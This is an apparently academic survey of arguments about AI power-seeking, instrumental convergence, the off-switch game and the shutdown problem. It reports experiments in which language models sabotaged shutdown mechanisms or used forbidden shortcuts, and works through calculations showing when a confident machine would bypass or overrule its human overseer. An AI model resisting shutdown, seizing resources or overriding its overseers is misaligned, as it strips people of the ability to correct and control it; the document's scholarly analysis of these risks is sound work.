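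Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple form of the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. If an agent violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that is certain to leave it worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and accepting such trades would show a lack of competence. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, and a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's then implies that it will behave in this way.

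### Two money pumps

The trades in this argument are money pumps. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the money pump against cyclic preferences to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in the 1950s. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells it with a corrupt dean who charges $20 for each swap of job contracts. The dean's scheme works like the pump on the agent that paid three fees to switch its backup provider from Alder to Cedar, then to Birch and back to Alder.

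That agent could escape by planning ahead. If it knows that it will get exactly three offers, it can see that accepting Birch would lead it to pay for Alder. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between stopping with Cedar after paying one fee and ending with Alder after paying three. It prefers Cedar to Alder even without the extra fees, so it stops. Philosophers have since devised money pumps that also exploit agents who plan ahead, so cyclic preferences remain hard to defend.

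A different pump targets incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent allocates computing time. Option A gives 100 hours to a drug search, A-minus gives it 99, and B gives 100 hours to a weather model. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. If offered B in exchange, it may accept, since it does not prefer A to B. If then offered A-minus for B, it may accept again. It has lost an hour of computing time and gained nothing.

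With the backup providers, the agent preferred each new contract to the one it gave up. Here the agent's preferences permit the trades but don't require them, so it could have refused either one. It might adopt a policy of trading only for something it strictly prefers. But then, if it started with A-minus and could reach A only by first trading for B, it would refuse B and never get A, which it prefers to A-minus.

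Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that avoids both mistakes. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it and excludes any that was strictly worse than another such plan available earlier. After trading A for B, the agent remembers that it could have kept A. Trading B for A-minus would complete a plan that was worse than keeping A, so the agent stays with B. If it starts with A-minus instead, staying there is worse than trading through B to A, so it accepts B.

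The rule refines one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent first strikes out every option it ranks below another. It then strikes out any option it considers exactly as good as one already struck out. Petersen proves that an agent using the refined rule never follows a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have followed, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. If the agent simply makes a new plan at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Some versions of Newcomb's problem violate that condition. The result still holds in those cases if the agent reasons backwards from the final choice, working out what it would do at each later step.

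Petersen argues that following the rule does not gradually lead an agent to behave as if its preferences were complete, which would defeat the purpose of leaving gaps in them. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water. An agent that had not foreseen all its options might narrow its choices over time, but only when new options appear, and Petersen proves a limit on how much they can narrow.

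In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as though it had complete preferences. If the plan involves keeping the off-switch unpressed, the agent may stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a preference, since an agent that picks B over A today might pick A tomorrow. But Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to switch off, and left that to other parts of Thornley's proposal.

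### What the argument predicts about real systems

Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds as an argument about how AI will behave, though Thornley has argued that it does not. Bales's own objections start with continuity, the axiom that rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is worth taking. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. Each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Gustafsson, whose book is the source of this case, claims that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, but Bales concludes that this one is not a true money pump. He also thinks that a capable AI might violate continuity in this way, for example if it were built to promote wellbeing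 and gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

He also doubts that competent agents always avoid exploitation. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it has cyclic preferences even though no member does. Companies still use majority votes despite fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages.

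The same may be true of AI. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and own the things it wants. Lying to the agent is often easier, and lies also work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Perfect consistency is also hard to achieve, because maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. Developers could put the same effort into something more useful, such as improving the system's understanding of financial markets.

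Bales's most damaging objection is that even if the argument succeeded, we couldn't use it to predict anything. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclic, but we can also describe it as preferring a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted every time. For any behaviour, we can write down a utility function that gives a positive value to exactly the acts the agent performed. So we can't predict what a system will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know something about its utility function.

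A weaker claim survives these objections. Competitive pressure probably pushes AI systems towards consistent choices, mostly in situations they meet often or where somebody might exploit them. Predicting more requires assumptions about their goals. Bales mentions goals with a broad scope, such as winning as many chess games as possible, with no restriction on when or where. An agent with a goal like that always has a use for more time and more computers.

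### Instrumental convergence and randomly drawn desires

In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised this thought. He claimed that certain aims would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list included surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added gaining power. On this view, even an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to take over more computers and remove anyone who threatened it.

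An agent may not be likely to pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is not likely to try to become a billionaire, since he would rather have the time it would take and the attempt might fail. He therefore tests the claim about pursuit directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a function *D*, which assigns a number to each way the world could be. He then supposes that *D* is drawn at random from all such functions and asks how likely Sia is to choose each act in a given decision. If she has *n* acts to choose from and the chance that she picks a particular one is above 1/*n*, then rationality alone has biased her towards it.

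In this model, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each over the other. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to hoard resources or redesign her own mind, because that would delay the milk. Still, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, two others each lead to a coin toss between two further outcomes, and Sia's liking for each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it tends to fall near the middle, while the certain outcome is more often very good or very bad. Sia picks the certain outcome about 36.6% of the time and each coin toss about 31.7% of the time. If there were only one coin toss, Sia would be equally likely to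 choose either act.

She also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose the left door leads to one outcome and the right door to a choice between two others. Each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the right door two times out of three. This bias can conflict with her bias against leaving things to chance, since a future with many choices is harder to predict. In a discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

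The third bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, because a later self with different desires might work against them. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources. There is none towards survival because a random *D* may assign a high number to a world without Sia.

Gallow thinks the best objection to his model is to how it assigns probabilities to desires. In the model, how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Most goals we can think of are more regular. An agent that likes a world with a million paper clips will probably like one with a million and one even more, and resources are useful to agents that want more of something. A model with more realistic goals might well produce a stronger bias towards resources, but it would also need more assumptions about what AI systems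 want.

### Power as a range of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes less about how goals are distributed and is more favourable to Bostrom's thesis. He describes a situation by the *lotteries* an agent can bring about from it, each a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He considers agents with random utility functions, assuming that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability, and that the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

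On Tarsney's simplest definition, situation X gives an agent more power than situation Y if the agent can bring about every lottery in X that it could in Y, plus others. A randomly chosen agent is then more likely to choose X than Y. For example, suppose that Y offers only tea, X offers tea or coffee, and half of all agents prefer coffee. Those agents choose X. The rest can get tea in either situation, so if they pick at random, half of them also choose X, and 75% of all agents end up there.

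If an option extends the range of probabilities an agent can give to outcomes in every direction, every agent with any preferences will choose it. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 50%, leaving the others at 25% each. With more money or computing power, it could give its favourite 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. Whichever outcome it favours, it would prefer to have the extra resources and would accept at least a small risk to get them.

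Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, just as being able to dance the Macarena is trivially useful if the ability has no downside. Tarsney accepts that these two results are elementary but thinks they matter because they cover other aims on Bostrom's list, such as survival. He assumes, with some idealisation, that a living agent could always bring about the same outcome as if it were dead by doing nothing, so survival keeps every option that death leaves open and usually adds more. In Gallow's model, however, a world where Sia exists but does nothing can differ from a world without her, and she might prefer the world without her. Their verdicts on survival may therefore depend on how finely they distinguish outcomes.

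Real choices rarely have such a simple structure, because taking one path usually closes off others. To compare more situations, Tarsney tries defining power in a way that ignores which particular outcomes an agent can control, so control over tea counts as much as control over coffee. Random agents still favour power under one version of this definition. But he also proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one random agents in general are more likely to choose.

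His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule one out and get an equal chance of the other three, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The value of each option depends on the shape of the agent's preferences:

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is terrible (0), the rest are good (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
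| One outcome is wonderful (1), the rest are worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Predicting which option a random agent will probably take requires knowing which kind is more common. Predictions about power-seeking therefore often require information about goals, even though the thesis was meant to work without it.

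This problem shrinks for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can expect to do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Whether an agent would try for it depends on what it can expect otherwise. If success leads to the best outcome, worth 1, and failure to the worst, worth 0, an agent that can expect 0.7 by leaving things alone will try only if its chance of success is above 70%. An agent that can expect only 0.1 will try at any chance above 10%. Tarsney expects the thesis to be informative if future systems are so capable that they have a good chance of total control. It may be fairly uninformative if they face many rivals, as people do.

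He leaves several questions open. An agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. One agent's power also need not come at another's expense, because agents compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

### From useful means to dangerous behaviour

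Some critics think Bostrom's thesis has a problem that arises before the question of how randomly chosen agents would behave. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis depends on what it means for an act to promote a goal. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. On a fit-based account, an act promotes a goal, roughly, if it brings the world closer to fitting that goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

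The meaning matters in Gallow's milk errand, where buying a chain of supermarkets makes you more likely to get your milk than doing nothing would, but not more likely than walking to the shop would. Gallow and Tarsney avoid this difficulty by asking which act has the highest expected utility, which already compares each act with all the alternatives. Sharadin's criticism is therefore stronger against Bostrom's informal argument than against their models.

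Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up the goal of making paper clips no longer has that goal, so it never fails to serve a goal it has. They conclude that abandoning a goal is not a failure of instrumental rationality.

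A defender of Bostrom could reply that the agent decides whether to protect its goal while it still has that goal. If someone offers to rewrite the goal tomorrow, the agent can work out today that the change would mean fewer paper clips. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires arises in the same way, because Sia evaluates the future by the desires she has when she chooses. The timing problem may show that a change of goals is not irrational in itself, but it would not stop an agent that compares whole futures from resisting the change, and a developer trying to correct the agent would still have to deal with that resistance.

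Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the broader problem that something that helps an agent achieve one goal may damage its others. He grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He applies the point to self-preservation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Staying switched on may help an AI finish its work, but if it also wants to respect people's wishes, letting them switch it off may serve its goals better overall.

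He also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to end human control permanently. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Tarsney's results are consistent with this, because his utility functions already combine everything an agent wants. An agent that can gain control only by overpowering humanity would give up every outcome in which people stayed in charge throughout, so strictly speaking it would never reach absolute power. If it values those outcomes enough, it will not try to take control. Whether it values them depends on its training. Thorstad argues that small errors in an AI's goals would not be enough for catastrophe.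 A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in the way Bostrom fears, a system would have to care far too little about human control, or care so much about something else that human control hardly counted.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons, which Thorstad offers as evidence that language models are unlikely to make this kind of mistake. The answer shows that the model understood the problem, but a model can understand a moral reason without acting on it, so experiments on behaviour are more informative.

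### Preferences and shortcuts in language models

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether language models make consistent trade-offs. They told each model to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Picking 3 also carried a stated penalty for the model, such as less computing capacity, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a separate version, picking 2 earned it free time. They varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at every level. A model with stable preferences might accept a small penalty for the extra point and refuse a large one.

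The researchers tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on six kinds of cost or reward, which gave 48 combinations. In 23 of them (47.9%), the model's choices varied significantly with the level of the cost or reward. By the paper's stricter standard, only five (10.4%) showed meaningful coherence, though the introduction gives this figure as 8.3%. In 26 combinations (54.2%), the researchers found no trade-off. They also tested whether models avoided shutdown only to earn points later, by telling them either that this was the last round or that more would follow. The results did not fit that explanation.

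These numbers do not show that the models violate the axioms. A model that always picks 3 makes no trade-off, but an agent that cared only about points would do the same, and that is compatible with the axioms. The experiment also offered no money pumps and did not test for cycles. The results are better evidence against the idea that these models have a single, stable set of concerns about their own future, though that evidence consists only of one-digit answers in an imaginary game.

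Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how models behave when given real tools and a job to finish. They built seven tasks like those a remote office assistant might face. In one, the model has to submit a training job before a deadline and can jump the queue by using someone else's account. In another, it has to finish an analysis before its machine shuts down and can tamper with the shutdown controls. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the instructions forbid the shortcut. They ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, 1,680 runs in all, and scored each run by checking the files and settings afterwards.

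The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models together. Three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that the model could finish only by taking the forbidden shortcut, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

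These results partly support both sides. The models used forbidden means more often when those means were necessary, as one would expect of agents pursuing a goal. But in most runs they obeyed the rules, even when that meant failing at the task, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent can have concerns besides its task. Earlier tests of resistance to shutdown found much higher rates, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions may explain much of the difference.

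Their benchmark records actions, not motives, so a model that took a shortcut may have misread the policy or repeated a pattern from training. Some of the shortcuts, such as moving credits from another team's budget, are ordinary, small-scale office misconduct. None of the models had a broad goal of its own or any prospect of near-absolute power, the conditions under which Tarsney's prediction is strongest.

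## The off-switch game: whether uncertainty makes a machine defer

If Bostrom is right about survival, most machines with a fixed goal have a reason to avoid being switched off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), Russell and three other computer scientists suggest designing a machine to satisfy a person's preferences while leaving it uncertain what they are. If the person reaches for the switch, the machine gains evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want, so it has no reason to stop her.

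### How the game works

Suppose a gardening robot is considering whether to cut down an old apple tree. The owner might be glad of the extra light, or she might love the tree. She knows which, but she can't write down everything she wants, so the robot has only probabilities. Call the value of the act to her *U*. The robot moves first and has three options. It can cut down the tree at once, bypassing her (disabling the off-switch is one way to do this). It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling her the plan and waiting while she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is always the same as hers:

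| Robot's move | Owner would let it go ahead | Owner would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |

A rational owner lets the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so deferring yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. In every possible state, that is at least as good as *U* and at least as good as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

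E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected utility of deferring, and the right side is the expected utility of the better alternative. So if the human is rational, deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative, because the human's decision could then improve on either alternative.

Suppose the robot thinks that felling the tree is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

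Act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is better than acting by 6, which is what the owner gains on average from being able to save the tree.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually ignore this kind of uncertainty. An agent that can't learn any more about its reward function behaves the same way if its designers replace the range of possible rewards with their average. A robot that treated felling the tree as worth exactly 1 would gain nothing by asking. The benefit of waiting also depends on the owner's decision tracking *U*. If lightning disabled the waiting robot half the time, whatever the owner wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

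### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't, or fail to press it when they should. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−20) = 7 − 13*e*

This is less than 1, the value of acting at once, if *e* is above about 0.46, so the robot would defer to almost anyone who does better than a coin toss. But suppose it is more confident, giving the good outcome a probability of 0.95 and the bad one 0.05. Acting is now worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the robot bypasses the owner if her error rate is above about 0.095. If it were 99.9% sure, it would bypass anyone who erred more than about 0.2% of the time.

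The more confident the machine is, the more reliable its overseer has to be for the machine to defer. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off-switch. But a machine can be confident and wrong, and that is when people most need to stop it.

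A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the human lets the act go ahead at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone human. If β is 5, the owner wrongly stops the robot about 12% of the time when felling the tree is worth 10, but wrongly lets it go ahead only about 2% of the time when felling is worth −20. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

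Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*)

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's decisions responding to *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the utility that would be lost if the human overruled the robot at random. If she decides by tossing a coin, π′ is zero, so deferring to her can't help.

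Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a machine built for unknown customers and found that it was most valuable to those customers when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more acts to choose from. The researchers also note that, in their game, the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information about her preferences. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn her preferences from them and then decide for itself.

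Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes. They show that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability *p* that the act is good, the average gain *g* if it is good, the average loss *l* if it is bad, and the probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ that the human decides correctly in the good and bad cases. Deferring is worth

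*p* × *r*₁ × *g* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₂) × *l*

(The theorem as printed has *r*₂ in place of 1 − *r*₂, but the last line of the proof is correct.)

In the formula, the owner's two kinds of mistake have very different effects. Suppose she never stops a good plan but lets a bad one through with probability *e*. In the first version of the example, deferring is worth 7 − 6*e*, which is always at least the 1 from acting at once. Even if she approves everything, the robot loses nothing by asking her, but she doesn't protect the tree. Now suppose she stops every bad plan but also stops good ones with probability *e*. The more confident robot expects 9.5 × (1 − *e*) from deferring, so it bypasses her if *e* is above about 0.105. A machine that expects its plans to be good therefore has a reason to bypass overseers who are too cautious, but not those who are too lenient.

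### Free information and Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about learning that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that can get free information before it chooses should never expect to do worse by getting it:

Σ P(*E*) × max EU(*a* | *E*) ≥ max EU(*a*)

The sum is over every piece of evidence *E* the agent might receive, and each maximum is over the available acts *a*. After receiving the evidence, the agent can still choose the act that looked best beforehand, so it loses nothing if that act still looks best. If the evidence favours a different act, the agent can switch and expect to gain.

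The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that learning doesn't change its options or its values. It also assumes that the agent is certain to *conditionalise*, which means replacing its probability for each claim, on learning *E*, with its earlier probability for that claim given *E*. The theorem can fail under both causal and evidential decision theory if acts are correlated with states, as in Newcomb's problem. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) examines these assumptions and gives two reasons why a machine uncertain about our preferences might still not defer.

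One reason the machine might not defer is that it might not value learning. This could happen if it doesn't maximise expected utility or isn't certain to conditionalise. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them, and so do some agents with imprecise probabilities. Neth thinks we might want to build such agents anyway, since many of us are sensitive to risk and ambiguity ourselves. An agent that maximises expected utility may still be unsure that it will conditionalise, because doing so exactly is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that any chance of failing to conditionalise, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

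Suppose instead, in the apple tree example, that the owner is always right but the robot might process her answer wrongly and then act on the wrong conclusion. The robot's later judgement is then as fallible as the owner's was before, so the arithmetic is the same. The robot that is 95% confident would rather not ask if it expects to make this mistake more than about 9.5% of the time.

Neth's other objection leaves all of Good's assumptions in place and drops the assumption that the machine is certain to learn what the person really prefers. In an example adapted from Russell, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the hotel's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking it is worth 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the hotel is worth 45 on average.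 Asking is therefore worth 40.5, slightly more than booking at once. Now suppose there is a probability ε that her answer doesn't match her preferences, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. Asking and doing as she says is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

If the error rate ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. If Rob were less confident and thought the value was between −40 and 60, the threshold would be about 31%. But for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob won't ask.

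Rob satisfies the conditions of Good's theorem, and so values information, but won't defer, because deferring means obeying Alice's answer as well as hearing it. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. There is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if so and lose only 5 if not, so Rob expects booking to be worth about 2.8 and would book despite her refusal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a confident machine may bypass a fallible human, and the arithmetic here is much the same. Neth mainly adds an explanation of why this undermines the purpose of the game. The hope was that designers wouldn't need to specify exactly the right reward function, because an uncertain machine would defer to us anyway. If its deference depends on the probabilities it starts with, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

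Neth accepts that a machine with reasonable starting beliefs should ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust, as the car should ignore the toddler. But a machine with strange starting beliefs would use the same reasoning. It might be confident that we would approve of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, and carry it out without asking. Designers could try to make the machine certain that people never give misleading answers, but it would then be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

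Neth's examples refute the claim that an uncertain machine will always defer, but they don't show how often it would fail to defer. Neth argues that people often send misleading signals about what they want and that a single failure could be irreversible, so those who rely on the game need to show that failures would be rare.

### Learning preferences from choices

In the original game, the machine starts with probabilities about what the human wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how it could learn them. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the message is a list of the human's choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The machine uses a statistical model to estimate her utility function from these choices and to calculate how uncertain each estimate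 is. It then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to use it, do nothing or defer to her.

The human in this model is *boundedly rational*. Random noise affects her comparisons, so she often gets close calls wrong but rarely makes a mistake when one option is much better. The results depend on whether she makes such mistakes and whether the machine is uncertain:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
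|---|---|---|
| Machine is certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Machine is uncertain | Deferring is best | It depends on the case |

A machine that is certain of the answer learns nothing by asking a human, so if the human might make a mistake, the machine does better to decide for itself. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but it isn't sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy choices. The machine never deferred when it used only the single most probable utility function, while three methods that kept track of uncertainty produced broadly similar decisions. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks. They didn't simulate an actual neural network, because they treat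 the single best estimate as equivalent to one.

If asking has a drawback, a machine that is certain won't defer even to a perfect human, and an uncertain one will defer only if the value of the answer outweighs the drawback. In the apple tree example, a perfect owner's answer is worth 6 to the less confident robot but only 1 to the more confident one. People who want machines to consult them should therefore keep the drawbacks of asking small.

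Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the human has no incentive to lie, because the machine is trying to maximise her payoff. But if she knows in advance that she will mistakenly reject the better option, she does best to send a message that misleads the machine about that choice. They expect honesty to be the best policy over many rounds but leave the proof to later work.

### Options that the human can't rank

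Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, and the rater can't rank accuracy against kindness. If she has to pick one, she may favor accuracy on Monday and kindness on Tuesday, contradicting herself. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a machine that tries to fit a single utility function to such choices will treat her as error-prone, even if she is fully rational. If the machine is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her.

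Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that neither option is better and to have the machine learn several utility functions at once. In this model, the human has incomplete preferences, and the machine adopts them because it is trying to satisfy them. No alternative then dominates deferring to a rational human, meaning that none is better by all her standards. This is weaker than the original result. If felling the tree is better by one of the owner's standards and worse by another, deferring may not dominate acting at once either, so the machine needs another reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues expect a machine that learns several utility functions to be more uncertain and therefore to defer more often.

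The same paper replies to several criticisms that match Neth's. It answers the objection that exact updating is intractable by arguing that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty. It answers the objection that machines won't have perfect access to our preferences by pointing out that the model already allows for human mistakes. These are good reasons to build machines that represent uncertainty, but they don't restore the guarantee. Approximate updating still leaves some chance of error, and whether a machine defers to a fallible human still depends on the case. Benavoli and colleagues accept that how a machine should keep updating its beliefs over time remains an open question. Their model also assumes that the human and the machine both know the machine's starting probabilities. They had already conceded in the signalling-game paper that this is unlikely in practice, so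 Neth's problem about starting beliefs remains unsolved.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

A different approach is to make the machine obey a shutdown command whether or not it thinks the human is right. Benavoli and colleagues propose this partly in response to Thornley's theorems about agents with a stop button. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers intend to take precedence.

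A simple way to give the command priority is to add a bonus to the machine's utility for obeying it. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10. The machine will obey if disobeying would let it finish only one more task, but it will disobey if it could finish eleven more. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the machine would have no reason to prefer a more valuable task to a less valuable one.

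Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a *lexicographic* utility. The machine ranks every plan that obeys the command above every plan that doesn't, and uses the amount of useful work only to break ties. These preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no amount of one good, here useful work, can make up for a loss of another, here obedience. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this order in, because the machine may not learn it from examples. If the examples don't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the machine will learn to choose whichever option people preferred most often, regardless of the command.

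Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its requirements are clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But a machine may be unsure whether its work could interfere with a later shutdown. If it gave obedience absolute priority, it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that risk slightly, much like Bales's agent that pays a penny for each reduction in a risk, however tiny.

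## The shutdown problem: theorems about agents with a stop button

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because of what it believes about the person at the switch, so strange beliefs can lead it to bypass her. Researchers on the shutdown problem look instead for preferences that would make a capable agent leave its stop button alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the problem as a small, formal part of the larger problem of building an agent that accepts correction. They call an agent *corrigible* if it does at least four things. It lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't try to deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. And it makes sure they can still correct it after it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

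Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about human preferences would be enough. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

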